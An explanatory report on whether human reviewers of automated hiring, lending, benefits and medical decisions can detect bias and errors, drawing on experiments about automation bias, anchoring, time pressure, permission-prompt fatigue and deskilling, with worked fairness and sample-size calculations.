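# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions: Whether People Can Detect Bias and Keep Control

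## Automated decisions and the people who review them

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person or case. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, banks to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and public agencies to check benefit claims. Many of these organisations also appoint a reviewer who can accept, change or reject the system's recommendations, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight for some uses. Reviewers are expected to notice when the system is wrong, including when it treats one group worse than another. Whether they can depends on the software and on their attention, their incentives and the authority their employers give them.

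Not every such system uses AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, also counts software that follows fixed, hand-written rules. These systems all do their work before a person makes the decision. In hiring, a system scores applications and a recruiter works from the scores. In lending, it assesses a customer's credit and a bank employee decides whether to grant the loan. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of the financial firms surveyed had AI for credit risk and underwriting at the pilot stage or beyond. For public benefits, datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes a system that extracts data from a claimant's documents, checks them against other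 records and drafts a ruling, which an official then approves and signs.

### How bias enters

In this report, a system is biased if it systematically treats groups differently, or makes mistakes about some more often than others, and relevant differences between the groups do not justify this. By this definition, a lender's refusal to lend to people with large unpaid debts is not bias, because those debts are relevant to the loan.

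Many current systems rely on machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes several ways bias can enter these systems without anyone intending it. The most familiar is through the training data, the past cases from which the system learns. In the 1980s a British medical school with too many applicants built a program to sort them, using its earlier admission files as examples. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the school's selectors had done so. Amazon reportedly dropped a tool for rating job applicants after it learned from historical data to prefer men. Training data can also mislead by leaving some cases out or over-representing others. Police record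 more crime where they patrol more, so a system that learns from those records will send them back to the same streets.

Bias can also enter through the choice of target, the outcome that the system predicts. An employer who wants "good employees" needs a measurable target and might choose punctuality. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer, live further from work and so arrive late more often, this choice puts them at a disadvantage, even where they do the job better and every record of lateness is accurate.

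Bias can also enter through a proxy, a feature such as a postcode that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a bank whose data contain nothing about skin colour. The bank's system learns that people from a certain postcode often default. If most of those people belong to one ethnic group, refusing them loans harms that group. Deleting the protected characteristic from the data therefore does not remove the bias. The bank might remove it by deleting the postcode too, but would lose some accuracy if postcodes also help predict repayment.

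### A hiring example, and two standards of fairness

In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 1,000 applications a month, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The same share of each group could do the job. The system recommends interviewing 250 people from A (50%) and 200 from B (40%). The selection gap, which is the share of one group selected minus the share of the other, is 10 percentage points. One recruiter reviews 50 files a day, so the month's applications take 20 working days and each file gets a little under ten minutes.

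No difference in qualifications explains the gap, so it counts as bias. It is less obvious what the employer should aim for instead. One standard is equal selection rates, meaning the system should recommend the same share of each group. Another is equal error rates, meaning it should reject the same share of qualified people in each group and recommend the same share of unqualified people in each group. These standards are different, and comparing them requires knowing how many applicants are qualified, so suppose that 250 in each group are. The first case in the table shows one way the system could then make its 250 and 200 recommendations. The other two cases are variations.

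| Case | Group | Qualified, of 500 | Recommended: qualified + unqualified | Selection rate | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring example | A | 250 | 225 + 25 = 250 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| | B | 250 | 180 + 20 = 200 | 40% | 28% | 8% |
| Equal selection rates | A | 250 | 225 + 25 = 250 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| | B | 250 | 175 + 75 = 250 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
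| Equal error rates, groups not equally qualified | A | 300 | 270 + 20 = 290 | 58% | 10% | 10% |
| | B | 200 | 180 + 30 = 210 | 42% | 10% | 10% |

In the hiring example, the system rejects 70 qualified people from B and 25 from A, but 90% of the people it recommends from each group are qualified. A recruiter who checked only the recommended files would see no difference between the groups.

In the middle case, there is no selection gap, but the system is still unfair by the other standard. It picks 250 people from each group, but in B it turns away 75 qualified applicants and puts forward 75 unqualified ones. The last case is a different vacancy, for which 300 people in A and 200 in B are qualified. The system errs equally often about both groups, but the selection gap is 16 points.

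When two groups are equally qualified, equal error rates lead to equal selection rates. A persistent gap in selection rates in the hiring example therefore shows that the system's error rates differ between the groups, but closing that gap does not show that the error rates have become equal.

A dispute over COMPAS, a system that courts in parts of the United States use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, involved a conflict of this kind. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher-risk and then not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind the system, disputed that this made it unfair. A risk score also has to mean the same thing for everyone, so that in each group, 80% of the people given an 80% risk go on to reoffend. Statisticians have shown that when the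 underlying rates differ between groups, a system cannot in general meet that requirement and also have equal error rates. The last case in the table has the same problem. Its error rates are equal, but a recommendation is right for 93% of the people recommended from A and 86% of those from B. An employer who tells a recruiter to "look out for unfairness" has not specified whether to look for unequal error rates or for recommendations that are right more often for one group.

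### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Organisations give people different roles in automated decisions. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, like the Spanish official who signs the benefits ruling. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and can intervene. In an example from datos.gob.es, a bank's system blocks suspicious transactions and an analyst can reverse the block. When the human is out of the loop, nobody checks the system's decisions as it makes them, which is reasonable for a building's air conditioning but much less so for a welfare claim. Some writers also describe a person "over the loop", who in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance, not single cases.

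Companies sell all of these arrangements. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 143 companies that sell AI to the financial sector about the most autonomous product they offer. For 21% of them, that product only recommends and a person decides, and for 29% it acts once a person approves. Both would count as in the loop here. For another 26%, the product acts on its own but a person can interrupt it, and for 24% it is fully autonomous.

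The recruiter in the hiring example is in the loop because no invitation or rejection goes out until the recruiter confirms it. But being in the loop does not guarantee influence over the outcome. A recruiter who confirms everything leaves all 1,000 applicants where the software put them. Zuiderveen Borgesius treats many of the discrimination risks of fully and partly automated decisions as similar because people short of time, context or skill may rubber-stamp what the computer proposes.

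### Four steps that can each fail

A recruiter can correct a wrong recommendation only if they see the information that would reveal the problem, notice it, judge what to do about it, and have the power to do it.

The division draws on a 2024 paper by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which argues that to reduce a system's risks, a person needs sufficient knowledge of the situation, the ability to change what happens, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Seeing and noticing both concern knowledge, but it helps to treat them separately because they fail for different reasons.

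Reviewers can't see a problem if the relevant facts never reach them. The recruiter may have a CV and a score, but no indication of what produced the score and no figures for groups A and B. Even when the facts are available, a reviewer may not notice them. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

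A reviewer who has spotted a problem may still judge the case wrongly, either because they trust the system over their own doubts or because they have goals other than a correct decision. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

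The power to intervene is the step that organisations most easily grant only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reviewers have real authority only if overriding a decision does not damage their careers where the employer measures throughput. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also counts handing the intervention to someone else as a way of intervening, which may be more useful than a veto for a recruiter who suspects that the scoring itself is at fault.

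Because each step depends on the one before, moderate weaknesses compound quickly. Suppose the recruiter succeeds at each step four times out of five, given success at the previous step. The chance of succeeding at all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the recruiter would correctly overrule the rejection of about 29 of the 70 qualified people from B whom the system rejected. If the recruiter corrected every other kind of error at the same rate and made no new ones, the selection gap would shrink from 10 points to about 6. These numbers are invented, and they are generous because they assume the recruiter is equally good at catching errors about both groups.

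### Why people expect a human to help

There is some reason to hope that human review will improve automated decisions. A person can take in context that the system lacks. For example, a recruiter may read in a cover letter that an applicant spent two years caring for a parent, while the software recorded only two years without a job. A person can also use discretion when a rule makes no sense in a particular case. Sterz and colleagues report hopes in the literature that people will be better than systems at weighing ethical considerations and social norms and at judging unusual cases, and that a person and a system together will decide better than either alone.

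The remaining reason is accountability. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter for an explanation, and the employer can hold the recruiter to it. But recruiters are not responsible for a decision just because their name is on it. *Don't blame me* (2026) points out that people are usually morally responsible for an outcome only if their actions caused it and they understood the situation well enough. In its drone-crash experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. A recruiter who cannot understand or change the scores is in much the same position.

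There are reasons to test these hopes before relying on them. Organisations often buy a system because they think it will decide better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Bias is even harder for staff to catch. The British medical school's program got its prejudices from the school's selectors, and it is hard to see why having another selector check its output would have removed them.

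*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes experiments in which people sometimes defer to a system even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, and sometimes discount a system that outperforms the human alternative because they have seen it make a mistake. It also cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention would help most.

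Results from face recognition are better. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that untrained people caught about 80% of the cases in which a system at its strictest setting had wrongly matched two faces, although their ability to tell wrong matches from right ones was only moderate. Their success varied considerably between algorithms, even those with similar error rates. Stricter settings produced fewer errors, but those errors were harder to catch. A good result with one system is therefore weak evidence about another, and an employer would have to test its own recruiter on its own software.

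*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that research on how people oversee systems at work is only beginning, and that the field consists largely of conceptual papers and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Yet organisations often have no safeguard other than the human reviewer. Of the 263 financial firms that answered the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's question about it, 65% did not monitor their AI models for bias or discrimination. In a firm like that, the employee reviewing one file at a time may be the only person with a chance of catching bias.

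## Why bias is hard to see one case at a time, and how often people notice it

In the hiring example, the system rejects 300 of the 500 applicants from group B each month. At group A's selection rate it would reject 250, so 50 more people in B miss out on a recommendation. The recruiter cannot identify these 50 because nothing in their files sets them apart. Most of them are qualified, and a careful recruiter may well recognise a qualified person whom the system has rejected. But the system rejects qualified people from both groups, 25 in A and 70 in B, and each of the 70 looks like an ordinary mistake when reviewed alone.

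A single rejection is also weak evidence. An applicant from B has a 60% chance of rejection under this system and would have a 50% chance under one that recommended both groups equally often, so rejection is only 1.2 times as likely under the biased system. A recruiter who initially considered the two systems equally likely should put the chance of bias at about 55% after seeing one applicant from B rejected. If the system then recommends the next applicant from B, the recruiter's estimate should fall to just under 50%.

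### How many decisions it takes

The recruiter could keep a tally instead, noting each applicant's group and what the system recommended. Chance will still blur the picture for some time. With n files from each group, the gap in the tally will typically miss the true gap by about one standard error, which at these selection rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.4 × 0.6 / n) = √(0.49 / n)

One day's work gives 25 files from each group and a standard error of 14 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point gap the recruiter is looking for. On about 28% of days, the tally would show at least as many recommendations for B as for A.

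How many files are enough depends on how often the recruiter is willing to be wrong. By a common convention, a test should raise a false alarm about a fair system only 5% of the time and catch a real gap 80% of the time. To keep false alarms to 5%, the recruiter has to ignore any gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To catch a real gap 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that line, or chance will too often push the tally below it. The true gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors:

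0.10 = 2.80 × √(0.49 / n), so n = 2.80² × 0.49 / 0.10² ≈ 384

That is 384 files from each group, or 768 in all, which takes the recruiter a little over 15 working days. The recruiter also has to record every recommendation by group, because nobody can remember all 768.

Smaller gaps take far longer to detect, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of files needed. If the system recommended 50% of A and 47% of B, the recruiter would need about 4,350 files from each group. Collecting them would take almost nine months at 1,000 applications a month, and in that time about 130 people in B would miss out on a recommendation because of the gap. A single month's files would reveal the gap only about one time in six.

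Comparing error rates would take fewer files because the difference is larger: the system rejects 28% of qualified applicants in one group and 10% in the other. The same calculation gives about 71 qualified applicants from each group, which the recruiter would see in under six days. But the recruiter would have to judge correctly whether each applicant is qualified, without relying on the system's score, and an employer whose recruiter could do that reliably would have little need for the system.

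Comparing selection rates avoids this problem only because the two groups in the example are equally qualified. A recruiter who found a 10-point gap in real files would still have to ask whether some relevant difference between the groups explained it.

### Identifying a discriminating employer

Regulators who look for discriminating employers face a similar problem. Researchers have long studied discrimination by sending made-up applications to real vacancies, randomly giving each a distinctively white or distinctively Black name, and comparing callback rates. This works well over thousands of vacancies. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) asked whether it could also identify which employers discriminate.

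They took data from an earlier American experiment that had sent four applications to each job, and fitted a model in which employers discriminate against Black applicants in some jobs and not in others. They estimated that employers discriminated in about 17% of jobs, and that in those jobs the odds of a callback were roughly 53 times higher for a white applicant than for a Black one. With two white and two Black applications per job, a regulator who wanted to be 80% sure before investigating would still catch almost none of the discriminators. Even an employer who called back both white applicants and neither Black one would have only a 62% chance of being a discriminator in this model, although another of their methods, which assumes less, puts the figure at 85% or more. An ordinary significance test at the 1% level would lead the regulator to investigate more employers, but most of those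 investigations would be mistaken.

Sending ten applications per job helps somewhat. The regulator would then catch about 7.5% of the discriminating jobs while wrongly investigating fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, that means finding about 13 of the 170 that discriminate and wrongly investigating one or two of the rest. Kline and Walters regard this as encouraging, and it is for a regulator, because 13 well-founded cases are plenty to work on. It is much less encouraging for a reviewer whose organisation expects them to catch every instance of bias.

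The regulator also has advantages that reviewers lack. Random assignment of the names removes any systematic difference in qualifications, and the regulator already knows from a large experiment how common discrimination is. A benefits official who sees ten claims from a minority group in a month has neither advantage. The recruiter in the hiring example has one advantage over the official, since all 50 files a day come from the same system, but the applicants are real people who differ in many ways at once.

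### Showing people the pattern

The recruiter opens one file at a time, which makes a group difference harder to see. Evidence for this goes back to a 1986 study by the psychologist Faye Crosby and colleagues, which Gilbert describes in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, a University of Michigan news article. Students read about an imaginary company that discriminated by sex in all ten of its departments. Half of them got the sex, performance and salary data in one large table, and the other half got it one department at a time. Those who saw the table were much more likely to spot the discrimination. Any one department could have had an innocent reason for paying women less, but that explanation presumably becomes harder to believe when all ten appear together.

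Some patterns are easier to see than others even in a good layout. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (*Psychological Science*, 1994) again used ten departments of an imaginary company and underpaid either the women or the men relative to their qualifications. People easily detected the unfairness when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They found it harder to detect when the better-qualified sex earned more, but by the wrong amount. For example, if the women in a department are much better qualified than the men and earn slightly more, their pay may look fair until one works out what the same difference in qualifications is worth elsewhere in the company. Two follow-up experiments in Rutte and Messick's *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers* (1996) confirmed that both the format and the amount of information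 changed how fair people thought the salaries were.

The salary results apply fairly directly to scoring systems. A recruiter will probably react if a weak applicant from group A scores above a strong applicant from group B. But a system that takes a few points off everyone in group B will reverse the order of only some applicants who were close to begin with, and those are the cases in which a recruiter is least sure who is better.

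People can miss bias even when they are shown the whole pattern. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar ran three online experiments with a total of 769 people, who looked at training pictures from a prototype system that recognised emotions in faces. In some versions the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black, so the system could be expected to confuse race with mood. In others, all the faces were white. When the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, most people noticed no bias. Sundar said in Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* that they missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face".

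Participants did notice bad performance. When the system got white faces right and Black faces wrong, they judged it biased, and according to Chen they then ignored the training data altogether. This makes sense for people who have no reason to know how training data shape a system, but it means that an organisation which shows reviewers where a system's data came from should not count on them to work out the consequences. Recognising that a lopsided set of photographs is unfair requires knowing how it will affect the system, whereas Crosby's students had to compare salaries, and lower pay for the same work is easy to recognise as unfair.

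### Correcting errors without noticing the bias

A German experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), comes closest to the recruiter's situation. In it, 260 people tried what they believed was a hiring algorithm for two jobs, manager and software developer. For each job they saw eight applicants with a photo, a name, an age, some qualifications and a score, and they could change the scores. Every applicant had an equally qualified counterpart among the eight. Half the participants saw nearly identical scores for counterparts, while the other half saw Turkish applicants who scored 10% lower than their German counterparts and never reached the final selection.

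Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants. Of the 130 people who had used the biased version, 54 (about 41%) said yes, but so did 15 of the 130 who had used the fair version. Some of the 54 were therefore probably guessing or voicing a general suspicion. The bias itself raised the share who said yes by about 30 percentage points.

Participants were better at correcting the scores than at saying whether they had noticed a bias. Those who had the biased version changed more scores, and overall the changes went in the right direction, lowering German applicants' scores and raising Turkish applicants' scores. But people who made larger changes were no more likely to say that they had noticed a bias. People who were dissatisfied with the final selection were more likely to say so, perhaps because that page showed two finalists, neither of them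 Turkish. The paper suggests that some people corrected scores that did not fit the qualifications without realizing that the mismatches were related to ethnicity. Others may have seen the pattern but been reluctant to call it bias.

The same split appears in a loan experiment by Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*. In the main comparison, 63 business students acted as loan officers and decided on 100 real past applications in ten rounds of ten. The researchers had randomly divided the applicants into a "Purple" and an "Orange" group so that the students' own prejudices would not affect their decisions. The biased system wrongly rejected 60% of the good loans in Purple and 20% of those in Orange. It also wrongly approved 20% of the bad loans in Purple and 60% of those in Orange. In each round, the students made a first decision,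 saw the system's prediction and made a final decision. Then they learned how every loan had turned out and how much money they had earned.

The biased predictions influenced the students' decisions. Compared with students who had an unbiased system, their final decisions had a gap in wrongful rejections that was 8 percentage points larger and a gap in wrongful approvals that was about 10 points larger. But the gaps in the system's own predictions were 40 points, so the students resisted most of the bias. They also improved with practice. In the last five rounds, they earned their imaginary bank $4,546 more per round than the biased system would have earned alone. Students with the unbiased system earned $2,395 less per round than that system would have earned alone.

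Yet when Luong and colleagues asked students whether the system had treated all applicants equally, the answers barely differed, at 4.8 out of 7 for the biased system and 5.1 for the unbiased one. Trust was about 15% lower among students with the biased system, which Luong and colleagues interpreted as implicit recognition of the bias. But the students may simply have learned that their system was often wrong, since the biased system was right about 60% of loans and the unbiased one about 80%. People who rely less on a system because it is often wrong will also undo some of its bias, even if they never notice it. Fairness ratings were lower in a trial with more time per round, but it had only nine participants, too few to support a conclusion.

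Correcting a biased score helps the applicant almost regardless of why the reviewer corrected it. But a recruiter who sees twenty corrected scores as twenty separate mistakes has no reason to report that the system is biased. Later applicants will then be scored with the same bias, and the next recruiter may not correct it.

### Whose bias people see

People look harder for bias against some groups than against others. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a deliberately clear task. Participants first learned that employees deserved a pay rise if their three performance scores averaged above 3.5, and practised until they could apply the rule. They then heard that there had been complaints about biased decisions and reviewed 256 cases, flagging any decision that looked biased. Each case showed the employee's name, portrait and scores, and the supervisors'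 decision. In the first study, the supervisors had refused a rise to half the women who deserved one and granted one to half the men who did not.

Because each person makes so many judgments, the researchers can separate two things that a simple detection rate combines. Sensitivity (d′) is how well someone tells biased decisions from unbiased ones, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence they need before they call a decision biased. A person with a low criterion catches more bias but also makes more false accusations.

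Participants suspected bias more readily when a decision harmed someone by refusing a pay rise than when it gave someone an undeserved benefit. They also suspected it more readily when the case fitted the stereotype of a woman losing out or a man gaining. Both harm and stereotype lowered the criterion (the amount of evidence participants needed before suspecting bias). Harm had a strong effect on the criterion but only a small one on sensitivity (the ability to tell biased decisions from fair ones). People were therefore hardly any better at recognising bias where they expected it, and they flagged more of the fair decisions along with the unfair ones.

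Expectations of this kind can be wrong. In one of the datasets that Kline and Walters analysed, at least 9% of jobs showed discrimination against women and at least 19% against men. A reviewer who thinks of discrimination only as something that happens to women would demand more evidence of discrimination against men, even though it was more common in that dataset. Jakob and colleagues point out that training people to spot bias will not help much with this, because their beliefs about how common discrimination is need to change.

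A reviewer's race may also affect whether they notice bias. In the experiments on training data, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. The German experiment tested attitudes instead, and reported that people with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias. This evidence is weak, because the statistical model behind it classified 73.5% of participants correctly, the same accuracy as guessing that nobody had noticed the bias.

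Reviewers do have the advantage of checking decisions that are not their own. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge had participants make decisions about people and then judge how biased various sets of decisions were. Participants saw more bias in algorithms that had learned from their decisions than in the decisions themselves. In some versions, according to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, the researchers showed participants their own ratings and told them an algorithm had produced them. The effect persisted in those versions, and also when participants could earn a bonus for matching another person's judgment of the same decisions. Participants were also more likely to correct decisions they attributed to an algorithm.

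This is somewhat encouraging for oversight, but participants saw less bias only in their own decisions. They saw just as much in other people's decisions as in those of algorithms. Seeing more bias in algorithms than in themselves also doesn't mean they judged the amount correctly in either. A recruiter who has confirmed an algorithm's recommendation may come to regard it as their own decision, and so may see less bias in it. People are also poor judges of how much a system has influenced them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though the two had shifted their answers by the same amount.

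### Why the results differ

These experiments gave people very different tasks, which may explain why people missed a blatant racial pattern in one but outperformed a biased system in another.

| Study | Bias | What people saw | Feedback on outcomes | Prompt to look for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Michael is better than Mehmet* | Scores 10% lower for Turkish applicants | 16 applicants, 4 of them Turkish | None | Question afterwards |
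| *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* | Happy faces white, sad faces Black, in the most skewed version | Training images, and in some versions the system's errors | None beyond those errors | Question afterwards |
| Luong and colleagues | 60% of good loans wrongly rejected in one group, 20% in the other | 100 loans in ten rounds | After every round, with pay at stake | Question afterwards |
| Jakob and colleagues, first study | Half the deserving women refused a rise | 256 decisions, after learning the rule | Only while learning the rule | Instructions beforehand |

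The strength of a bias only partly explains whether people notice it. Most people missed the bias even when every happy face in a set of pictures was white and every sad face was Black. A strong bias is easier to notice when it produces results that people can recognise as errors, as it did in the loan experiment.

Repetition and feedback seem to have made the difference there. Students who followed the system in round one could see by the end of the round what they had lost by doing so, and had nine more rounds to do better. The participants in the German hiring study never learned whether a score was right, and had only four Turkish applicants to go on. But the students in the loan experiment also got much better feedback than real loan officers do. The researchers used loans that a lender had actually made, so they could tell students whether an applicant they rejected would have repaid.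 A bank never learns this about the people it turns down. Wrongful rejection was the error that hurt the Purple group, and real lenders and employers get less feedback on it than on any other error.

Prompting also affects the figures, though less obviously. The German researchers named the favoured group in their question, which made it easier to say yes, but they asked only after the task, when participants could no longer look more carefully. Without the question, fewer than 41% might have raised the matter. The pay-rise participants knew beforehand what to look for, but they also had a rule that settled each case. They could flag an unjust decision from the scores alone, without considering the employee's gender, so their success would not show that they could detect a group pattern.

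The recruiter in the hiring example works under worse conditions than most of these participants. The bias is weaker than in the loan experiment, the files arrive one at a time, and there is no rule for deciding who is qualified. The employer could easily tell the recruiter to watch for bias and provide a running count of recommendations by group. Feedback would be harder to provide, because the employer would have to interview some applicants the system rejected to find out how many could have done the job.

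## How attention, workload and lost skill weaken review

Reviewers miss errors that are visible in a single file, as well as bias against a group, which shows up only across many files. Most of the evidence on single-file errors comes from medicine and software, where researchers can usually establish the right answer. Little of it concerns bias, but it still applies, because a recruiter who stops reading files closely will miss unfair rejections along with other mistakes.

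### Following the system against the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a recruiter might confirm a system's rejection of an applicant whose CV lists everything the job requires. Automation bias can also make people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other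 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The researchers had simulated the system, and its error rate may not match that of a real product.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias with a real AI system. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts assessed the same images with the AI's estimates. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a common DNA test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert moved across that threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with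 a wrong one in the other 38, so the automation bias rate was about 7% (38 of 560).

That rate looks low beside the mammogram results partly because it is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate among wrong AI estimates must be higher. But people sometimes judge the same image differently the second time, and no group did the second round without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway. The AI also made the experts more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

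### Anchoring on a number already seen

People can also move part of the way towards a system's answer. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has already seen. Researchers often measure the shift as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of the pathology data, the experts' earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically gave advice a weight of only about 0.3.

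Moving towards advice can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates of similar quality is usually better than a single estimate. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although not as far. Anchoring could therefore preserve some of a system's bias even when the reviewer is impartial. If a recruiter would have given an applicant from group B a score of 70, but sees a biased score of 60 and settles on 65, half the bias remains.

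### Time pressure

The pathology experts worked against a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round. The AI misled them in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, but when it did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. The weight they gave the AI was also higher with the countdown, at 0.48 compared with 0.41.

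With only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in frequency. A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for a backlog, and Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. Giving a recruiter five more minutes per file will not necessarily make them more independent of the score.

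### When a good system gets worse

Reviewers also have to notice when a system that used to work well stops working well, for instance because its inputs have changed. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants, described as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system that they believed was 96% accurate. The researchers set the system to be right about 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording.

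In the first stage, participants classified 81% of recordings correctly with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. In the second and third stages, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its answer. In the last stage, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers. Participants were right 58% of the time, so they must have accepted 42% of its errors. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

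Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. The researchers expected this to help, but in the last stage this group got only 52% right, about the same as guessing. The group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The accuracy of the judge-first group's initial answers had not changed significantly over the four stages, so these participants could still do the task, but they abandoned correct answers after the AI contradicted them.

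Their confidence in their initial answers had also fallen faster than their trust in the AI. One possible reason is that a disagreement does not reveal who is wrong. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time without help, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's:

| Stage | AI correct | Expected disagreements in ten recordings | Physician right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
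| 2 | 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
| 3 | 50% | 5 | 80% |
| 4 | 0% | 8 | 100% |

This physician should usually defer to the AI in the first stage and usually overrule it in the second. The only warning would be about two more disagreements in ten recordings, which could just as well mean the recordings had become harder. The last stage is more difficult to explain this way, because eight disagreements in ten should make anyone suspicious.

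The AI's decline in the experiment was unusually steep and always followed the same order. Apart from the recording, participants knew only the patient's age group and sex and where on the body the recording was made. A hospital's system might deteriorate more slowly, which would make the problem harder to notice, but doctors there would have other evidence to compare with the AI's answer.

### Long sessions and rare errors

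Attention also declines during long stretches of checking. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

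Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than with their own code. Those who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one may have been faster and less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But even the early figure of 17% is low for a command meant to be obvious.

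Rare errors are hard to catch even for a reviewer who is not tired. Suppose the recruiter in the hiring example suspects 80% of the system's wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. The system makes 140 errors in 1,000 applications a month, so the recruiter would have 112 justified suspicions and 86 unjustified ones. With a system that made only 10 errors, the recruiter would have 8 justified suspicions and 99 unjustified ones. After a few months, many people would reasonably conclude that their suspicions were not worth pursuing. They would demand more evidence before calling a recommendation wrong, and so miss more of the few errors there were.

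### Losing the skill that review requires

A better system also gives its reviewer less practice, which leaves the reviewer less prepared when the system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to AI. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave people the hardest part, which is watching for failures and taking over when something unusual happens. Doing this well takes skill and a good understanding of the current situation, and people get both from routine work that the machine now does.

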